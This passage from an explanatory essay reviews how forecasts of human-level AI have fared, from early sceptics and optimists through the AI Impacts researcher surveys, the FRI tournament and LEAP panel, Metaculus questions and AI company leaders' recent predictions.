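| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed on an ordinary reading |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, latest likely date | 2030 | Pending |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | 2033 | Pending |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, 50% chance | 2028 | Pending |

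If current systems already count as AGI, then AGI arrived earlier than Legg predicted. The older failed forecasts would still be wrong under any definition, because no machine of 1980 or 2000 came close to AGI.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic of the early period, pointed out in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that no program could play chess even at amateur level. Two years later a program from MIT beat him, which is the story usually told about him. The loss embarrassed him, but he had described the programs of the day and had not predicted when later ones would improve or how well they could ever play.

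Dreyfus was also too pessimistic about how far programs could get by searching. He argued that strong players see at once where the promising moves lie, rather than working through long lists. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov largely by searching. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but that was not evidence of how well a machine could play by a different method.

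His broader criticism has held up much better. Muehlhauser read the 1965 report expecting to disagree, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was easy to misread because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods.

Other sceptics made claims that have clearly failed. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which a computer cannot have, but software now translates most ordinary text well. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in March 2016.

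Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made some of the best forecasts of the period. In 1963 he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within "the next decade or two" unless brain science made a breakthrough. He was right, since such networks did not dominate AI until the 2010s. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine whose components worked together in large groups, with no single component having an easily described job. This fairly describes the neural networks that now do both tasks. He gave no date for human-level AI, but thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off.

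### The early surveys

Surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general expected than the forecasts of famous individuals. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, ran the earliest known survey about human-level AI in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at "adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years and 42% answered more than 50 years. Some summaries put almost all the answers beyond 20 years, which overstates how cautious the group was.

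The median answer to Michie's survey fell between 1992 and 2022, or at about 2014 if the answers in that range were evenly spread. More than half of the respondents chose periods that have now ended without adult human-level AI in the full sense. The 42% who said more than 50 years have been right so far. Michie did not ask how confident respondents were, so we can't compute a Brier score.

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, but several followed within a few years. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. The median estimate was that a machine would pass the Turing test in about 2040, meaning that it would be mistaken for a person in conversation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got 35 responses to a survey at a 2011 Oxford conference, and the median estimate for human-level machine intelligence was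 2050.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups, including the highly cited scientists whose median date was 2050, and 170 replied. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI timelines, gives the combined median as 2040, but it mistakenly gives the number of participants as 550.

| Survey | Answers | Event | Median date |
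|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Adult human-level intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| Baum and the Goertzels, 2009 | 21 | Machine passes the Turing test | About 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Most human professions, done as well as a typical person | 2040 |

The three later medians are still in the future. These samples probably lean towards early dates, because people who attend a conference on AGI tend to think it is achievable. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that choosing an optimistic group can make the median around two decades earlier. The effect looks smaller within Müller and Bostrom's survey, where participants at AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, ten years earlier than the highly cited scientists' median.

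### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala wanted to know whether experts were any better than other people at predicting when AI would arrive. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from publications since 1950. The researchers worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of AI. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

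Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the date by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the median answer from a group of experts. When someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used the date unchanged, because the collection contained few such predictions, split about evenly between the two kinds. He also had to decide how to treat phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or an end date. He and Sotala marked 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert.

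The experts often disagreed by 50 years or more. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failures.

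They also tested the idea that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, which the editor Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the forecaster was likely to live. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the law.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is weaker than it looks because, with 62 and 33 predictions, chance could easily hide a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. The comparison with failed predictions has a more serious flaw. A prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 47 years away, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range predictions. The failed predictions were also among the 95 they were compared with, so some resemblance was unavoidable.

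AI Impacts, which studies forecasts of AI, later reported that errors in the original analysis cast doubt on the finding about experts and non-experts. The page where it reported this gives no details of the errors, so it is unclear whether the finding would hold once they were corrected. Even if it did, AI Impacts notes, non-experts might be repeating what experts had told them.

The data have problems too. Muehlhauser found that the compilers often worked without the original sources, that secondary sources frequently misreported forecasts, and that several relevant forecasts were missing. The version of the collection he used contained 65 individual forecasts, most from a few groups, such as the people Kruel interviewed.

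Reducing each answer to one year also hides that respondents had different kinds of machine in mind, which could arrive decades apart. Kruel put much the same question to everyone, but AI Impacts points out that Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine that could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

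AI Impacts drew a milder conclusion from the wide disagreement. If experts' dates differ by a century, most of them must be wrong by decades, but their median could still be informative. AI Impacts also found that older predictions, except the very earliest, had about the same range of waiting times as recent ones, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events.

### Is AGI "always twenty years away"?

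Armstrong and Sotala's peak at 16 to 25 years is the main evidence for the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. In a variant called Platt's law, it is always thirty. Neither is literally true, since about two thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. Some forecasters have also kept the same date as it approached, such as Kurzweil, who has predicted 2029 since 1999.

Repeating "twenty years" for decades isn't necessarily a mistake either. Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, like a number coming up on a roulette wheel. The chance of n years without it is (1 − h)ⁿ. For a median of 20 years,

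(1 − h)²⁰ = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 3.4%

If AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is 20 years ahead, and the chance of ten years without AGI is the square root of 0.5, or 71%. If those ten years pass without AGI, the chance per year is still 3.4% and the median is again 20 years ahead, so a forecaster can correctly say "twenty years" both times.

This defence gets weaker over a longer period, such as the 70 years from the field's founding at a Dartmouth College conference in 1956 to 2026. If the chance of AGI is 3.4% a year, which makes the median wait 20 years, the chance of no AGI in that time is only about 9%. With a median wait of 50 years, it is 38%. Someone who considered the two medians equally likely in 1956 should now give the 50-year one a probability of 81%, if the lack of AGI is the only evidence. A forecaster who does not know the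 yearly chance should therefore expect a longer wait as the years go by, unless progress in the field gives a reason to keep the estimate at 20 years.

We can distinguish belief in a constant yearly chance of AGI from wishful thinking by asking forecasters for more than their median. A forecaster who believes the chance is 3.4% a year must give AGI a 16% chance of arriving within five years and a 25% chance of taking more than 40. Someone who says "twenty years" but gives almost no chance to the next five is assuming something else, perhaps a research programme that needs about that long. In that case, the forecast time remaining should shrink as the work gets done. If it stays at 20 years, the forecaster should be able to explain what went wrong.

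Good's forecasts fail this test. His 1959 range began 13 years ahead, so he was not assuming a constant chance each year. By 1970, about nine of the original 20 years remained, but he now expected to wait another 24. He had changed his mind about how hard the problem was. That was not dishonest, but it means the first forecast was wrong rather than unlucky.

The respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey did not assume a constant yearly chance either. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. With a constant yearly chance and a median of 2040, the 10% date would have been about 2017 and the 90% date after 2100. The respondents thought arrival was unlikely in the first few years and fairly concentrated after that, so the wait they forecast should not stay the same length as time passes.

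Forecasts of smaller steps are another useful check because they can be tested sooner. If a forecaster also predicts when AI will reach milestones in chess, translation or exams, and it reaches them at about the predicted rate, the date for AGI deserves more trust. Simon's chess prediction had failed by 1967, which should have made him doubt his other dates. It would also help to compare people who gain from an early date, such as those raising money for AI research, with equally well-informed people who do not. Armstrong and Sotala's two groups differ in expertise, so they cannot provide that comparison.

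### Was the field always over-optimistic?

According to Muehlhauser, over-optimism about human-level AI was mostly confined to 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a possibility within a few decades, partly because they remembered how the earlier forecasts had turned out. The search behind the collection of predictions found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power.

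The boom of the 1980s is only an apparent counterexample, because companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied a human specialist's rules to a narrow task. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. One expert system, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers tried to calm the excitement and coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984 to warn of what would follow if expectations ran too high.

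The early optimists did not convince everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered a bet about the IBM 704, a large computer of the time (a 2015 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast). He bet that it could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

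Muehlhauser based his conclusions on a short study of histories and published forecasts. Early researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to publish a date than those who expected it. He thinks he might well have believed optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the subject in the 1960s, mostly talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits he can't know how their arguments would have struck him without hindsight.

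## How have expert surveys and forecasting platforms done since 2016?

AI researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2016. In the largest series of surveys, the year by which they give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance has moved from 2061 to 2042. Both dates are still in the future, so it is too early to tell which forecast was better. But researchers and other forecasters also predicted when AI would reach smaller milestones, and some of those predictions can now be checked. AI reached most of the writing and mathematics milestones among them earlier than predicted, in one case by about 25 years, but it was late with at least one physical task.

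### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group that re-examined Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions, has run nearly the same survey four times. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The second, in 2022, went to half the recent authors at the same conferences. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four venues and offered each participant $50. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

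| Survey | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The last survey's 2,052 replies include people AI Impacts had invited by mistake. It removed them and analysed 1,580.

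The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the second and third surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months. The four added venues don't explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences and from the added venues gave very similar answers.

Respondents' dates for specific tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, and on average the 50% date came forward by only one year. For 11 of the tasks, it moved later. One explanation is that ChatGPT changed researchers' general sense of how close human-level AI was more than it changed their view of any particular task. Another is that they already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates couldn't come forward by 13 years.

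The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance has instead moved later. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The year 2025 has passed without HLMI, but the 2016 respondents had thought that likely, so it is only slight evidence for their forecast.

### How wording moves the date by decades

In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 77 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

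Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

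The 2016 answers contain a similar contradiction. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away, but those asked about the job of AI researcher put its automation 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. HLMI would have to be able to do AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI to do everything better than people and most jobs to remain unautomated for generations afterwards. More likely, few of them had checked whether their answers were consistent.

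In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents supplied the years and 34 years away when they supplied the probabilities. Part of this gap may come from how AI Impacts turns answers into dates. Respondents who supplied probabilities gave one each for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. If someone answers 5%, 15% and 30%, AI Impacts has to estimate their 50% date by extending a fitted curve past 40 years. This matters even more for FAOL, whose 50% date in 2023 was 93 years away.

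Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst has to make judgement calls both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. The second step can matter a lot. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 95%, 90%, 45%, 40% and 35%. The average is 61%, so the averaged forecast reaches 50% before 2050. But the median answer is 45%, and three of the five think HLMI probably won't arrive by 2050. AI Impacts uses the average, which gives people with extreme views more influence than the median would.

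A change of five or ten years between surveys is therefore small compared with the effect of the wording. It is still meaningful if the wording stays the same, because the same distortion should then affect both surveys. The forecast date moved so much earlier in 2023 that even the wording that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

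Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the result is off by an unknown amount. The 2016 team compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This comparison can't show whether respondents were unusually excited or worried about AI. The invitations did not mention the topic in detail, which should have made that less likely.

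In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the gap between Asia and everywhere else had shrunk to 11 years. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted researchers' dates in 2016, so the famous researchers journalists quote were no more likely than others to expect HLMI early.

The surveys probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in 2025, and found the academics more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Including more company researchers would therefore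 probably make the surveys' forecast dates earlier, though it's less clear that it would make them more accurate. Company researchers see unreleased systems first, but their careers and often their shareholdings depend on rapid progress.

A much smaller poll shows that an easier definition leads to earlier forecasts. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 43.7% expected one within five years. That puts the median answer around 2030, 12 years before the HLMI date. With 103 people, the 22.3% could easily be off by eight percentage points by chance. Just over half said that AGI needs a fundamental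 breakthrough, so some of those who expect it soon must also expect the breakthrough soon.

### Milestones that can be checked

The 2016 respondents predicted dates for HLMI and 32 smaller milestones. They gave 20 of the smaller milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a milestone can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it.

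The table compares some of the 2016 dates with what happened. It also includes one milestone from the 2022 tournament described below. Each predicted year is a median date.

| Milestone | Predicted | What happened | Is it disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not reached by then | Little |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About 2023 | Yes, for less common languages |
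| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021 | Yes, over what the system had seen |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022–2023 | Yes, over detection |
| Beat the best Go players after as many games as a human plays | About 2034 | No accepted case | Pending |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2025 | Yes, over test conditions |
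| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 | Little |

The Go forecast, a date in the 2030s, was for a program that learns from only as many games as a top human player, so the milestone measures how efficiently a machine learns. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began, did not meet that condition. AlphaGo had played many millions of games against itself, while Lee had perhaps played 50,000 in his life.

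The Python question had a similar condition. A system had to write code for a simple method such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex could write such programs in 2021, three years early on an ordinary reading of the question. But its training data contained many copies of quicksort, so a strict judge could say that it remembered the answer rather than working it out.

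To meet the survey's essay milestone, AI had to write an essay that would get a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. Detectors in 2016 looked for copied passages, and ChatGPT's essays are mostly not copied. Teachers now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing, and it sometimes catches these essays. Since nobody meant that kind of software in 2016, it seems fair to say that AI met the milestone around the end of 2022 or in 2023, about three years earlier than forecast.

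Translation is the least clear case. The milestone required translating most kinds of text in most popular languages, but only as well as a bilingual person with no training as a translator. Language models probably reached this level in 2023 for widely used languages. A stricter judge could put the date a year or two later, which would make the forecast almost exactly right.

The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top student scored 90. The model used a great deal of computing time and was not tested under contest conditions. But the survey question was about performance and set no limit on computing, and the date respondents predicted was about 25 years too late.

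Laundry was the opposite case. In 2022 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a robot that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour, which was fast for a robot but too slow for a clothing shop employee.

If the 2016 medians were well calibrated, about half the milestones should have come early. Of the five whose outcome is known, four did. This is weaker evidence that researchers were too cautious than four independent results would be, because large language models produced all four. The selection also favours tasks with well-known outcomes. Scoring the survey properly would mean judging all 20 milestones that respondents expected within ten years, including obscure ones that no laboratory has attempted.

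### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams to try to change each other's minds. FRI paid for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because many of the questions concerned the year 2100. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts on the largest risks closer together.

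The superforecasters were cautious about AGI in the tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out. They gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge of whether it had arrived.

In 2025 FRI checked the forecasts whose dates had passed. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three standard tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts, AI achieved results to which the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%. The superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%.

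The Mathematical Olympiad was the worst miss. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores on that question were

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 and (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One result proves little, but the three tests point the same way, and together they suggest that the superforecasters' usual method served them badly here. That method starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts cautiously for the details. It works well for elections and wars, where most years resemble the last, but tends to lag behind a technology that is improving quickly.

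Across all the questions that had resolved, on AI and other subjects, FRI found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. People who feared human extinction were also no more accurate in the short run than people who did not. The check therefore gives a reason to distrust both groups' forecasts of AI test results, but it doesn't show which group's view of the distant future is more likely to be right.

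### The LEAP panel

FRI's newer project surveys a standing panel every month to track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panelists as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their answers with the general public's. FRI also puts the questions to superforecasters.

In the spring of 2026 the panel dated AGI. The test was demanding, since AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047. Both dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and people who repeat them often leave that out. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For someone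 who holds both median views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

so that person's true median date is later than 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance would have to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

The phrase "most panellists will agree" gives the question a clear outcome without an agreed official definition of AGI, but it makes people predict other people's opinions. For an earlier question of this kind, about three scenarios for AI in 2030, FRI first reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" scenario a 23% chance. The experts had actually estimated the share of panellists who would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. FRI corrected the wording after readers objected, as comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show.

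The two statements can differ widely. Suppose everyone is certain that progress will be moderate, but also expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid. The average answer is then 23%, although everyone gives rapid progress no chance. The expected share of the panel matches the probability only if panellists would all agree on which scenario had happened.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons are easier to check. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

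Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days means doubling about every seven months (216 days), which is close to METR's average since 2019. But METR reported in January 2026 that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. If the 80% horizon kept that pace, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of 2026. Experts therefore seem to have expected the recent acceleration to end almost immediately. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, although doubling every seven months would get there in late 2027. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

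On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. The forecasts for 2026 use the stricter measure of 80% success and remain open until 31 December. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks, so this scoring method may become unusable before the longer-range forecasts are due. In another 2026 report, FRI concluded that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

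Experts' forecasts vary widely around the median. FRI asked experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The public was more cautious than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts, Portfolio reports, and the median expert expects much less of AI than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

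### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and change them at any time. It combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Two of its questions describe different machines, but the median date for each is often quoted as "the date of AGI".

The easier question asks for the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do four things:

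- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an old competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
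- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The harder question leaves out the word "weakly". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges can send it pictures and sound and try to identify it as a machine. It must control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with at least 75% in every subject, and score at least 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems.

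| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Around the 2040s | About 50 years away |
| Spring 2022 | Fell from about 2042 to about 2028 | Later than for weakly general AI |
| Early 2025 | Before 2028 | About 2031 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The readings before 2026 are approximate. Most of the fall in the first column happened within a few weeks in 2022, when Google and DeepMind announced several strong models. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

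The date for weakly general AI then moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, although AI improved rapidly over those months. A forecast can slip simply because time passes without the event, even if nobody becomes more pessimistic about AI. The median now also depends partly on when somebody will run all four tests on one system and publish the results, and AI companies have little reason to spend effort on a video game from 1984.

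AI has met several of the criteria separately. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, though outsiders can't check how many SAT papers were in its training data. By 2022, models trained specifically on Winograd schemas had passed 90%. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The conversations lasted only five minutes, so someone applying the criteria strictly might not accept the result. Montezuma's Revenge is the main obstacle. Programs have explored the whole game, but only after far more than 100 hours of play, and those programs could do nothing else.

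On the harder question, Google reported an average of 90% on MMLU in December 2023. The requirement of 75% in every subject may be impossible to meet honestly, because the test's answer key contains mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined in 2024, and a system that knows virology will lose marks on those. No system is known to have passed the two-hour Turing test or built the car. Both questions remain open, the first largely because of one old game and the second because it still requires a robot with skilful hands.

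### Does early success on tests mean early AGI?

Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests in the 2016 survey, in the 2022 tournament and, according to FRI, on the LEAP panel. These underestimates may suggest, but don't prove, that their AGI dates are also too late.

The 2016 survey illustrates the assumption behind that conclusion. Respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam students in about 2050 and to reach HLMI 11 years later, in 2061. AI reached the Putnam milestone in 2025. If the respondents were right about the 11-year gap, HLMI would now be due in 2036. But the early success may mean that contest mathematics is further from general ability than people thought, in which case the gap is longer and HLMI need not come any sooner than 2061. Both are probably partly true, which would justify a date between 2036 and 2061. Respondents to the latest survey gave 2042 for HLMI,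 but they answered before the Putnam result.

There are good reasons to think that AI improves faster on tests than in general ability. Tests need questions whose answers can be marked, and developers can train systems most easily on such tasks. Published questions can also leak into training data. Real jobs involve unclear goals, long projects and, often, physical work. AI missed the forecast date for folding laundry but could write essays earlier than forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models now beat experts with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science, but that experts still disagree about how far and how soon AI will advance in specialised fields.

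This objection has limits, because sceptics rarely said beforehand that a gold medal in mathematics would not be evidence about AGI. In 2016 many researchers thought AI was decades away from mastering contest mathematics, which seemed to need real reasoning. If people discount a test only after AI has passed it, no result can show them wrong. METR's time horizons also meet part of the objection because they measure longer software tasks that resemble paid work, although these tasks too have clear instructions and automatic marking.

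*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, scored a set of forecasts for 2025 and offers the most direct evidence on whether success in forecasting test results carries over to forecasting AGI dates. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, whose small lead was not statistically significant. The two sides can agree on next year's test scores and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about how much high scores change the wider economy. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 and at one point had a median forecast of about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away.

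Forecasts of how people use AI at work should do more than further tests to show whether those who expect AGI soon are right. The median LEAP expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, compared with the public's 10%. A result far above 18% would support those who expect AGI soon, though it would measure how much AI helps workers rather than whether it can replace them.

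## How have predictions of AGI within a few years fared?

The best-known predictions that AI would overtake people by 2025 failed. Most of the others made since 2016 for dates before 2030 are still pending, and one of the boldest, the scenario AI 2027, is so far only months behind schedule. In September 2026, senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a testable definition.

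### Musk's dates

In 2020 Elon Musk predicted "vastly smarter" AI within five years, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a tally of failed forecasts. In 2024 he kept to the same deadline, writing that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* graded this mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. A system can be better than most people at mathematics, even winning medals, but unable to remember yesterday's conversation as a child could.

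Musk's next date for AGI was the end of 2026, according to *Timeline* (2026), a collection of forecasts by well-known people. He also gave Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, about a 10% chance of achieving AGI. These views are consistent only if he expects another system to reach AGI first. His forecast runs until 31 December and will very probably fail, unless one accepts the claims that AGI already exists.

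The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 45% probability of AGI by the same deadline. If AGI does not arrive by then, his Brier score will be 0.45², or about 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Musk's score will be 1 if he meant his date literally, as a certainty.

A short-range forecast of AGI can also be easy to test. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. This definition was narrow, but it left little doubt that his forecast was wrong.

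### What the heads of AI companies said

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners across many fields. In March 2025 Anthropic forecast that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* It gave Anthropic some credit for making the forecast, tried to make it precise enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true. It also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions that outsiders could check before the deadline.

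The forecast had not come true by November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment found, among other things, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An AI at Nobel level across many fields presumably could make them. The forecast still has a few months left to come true.

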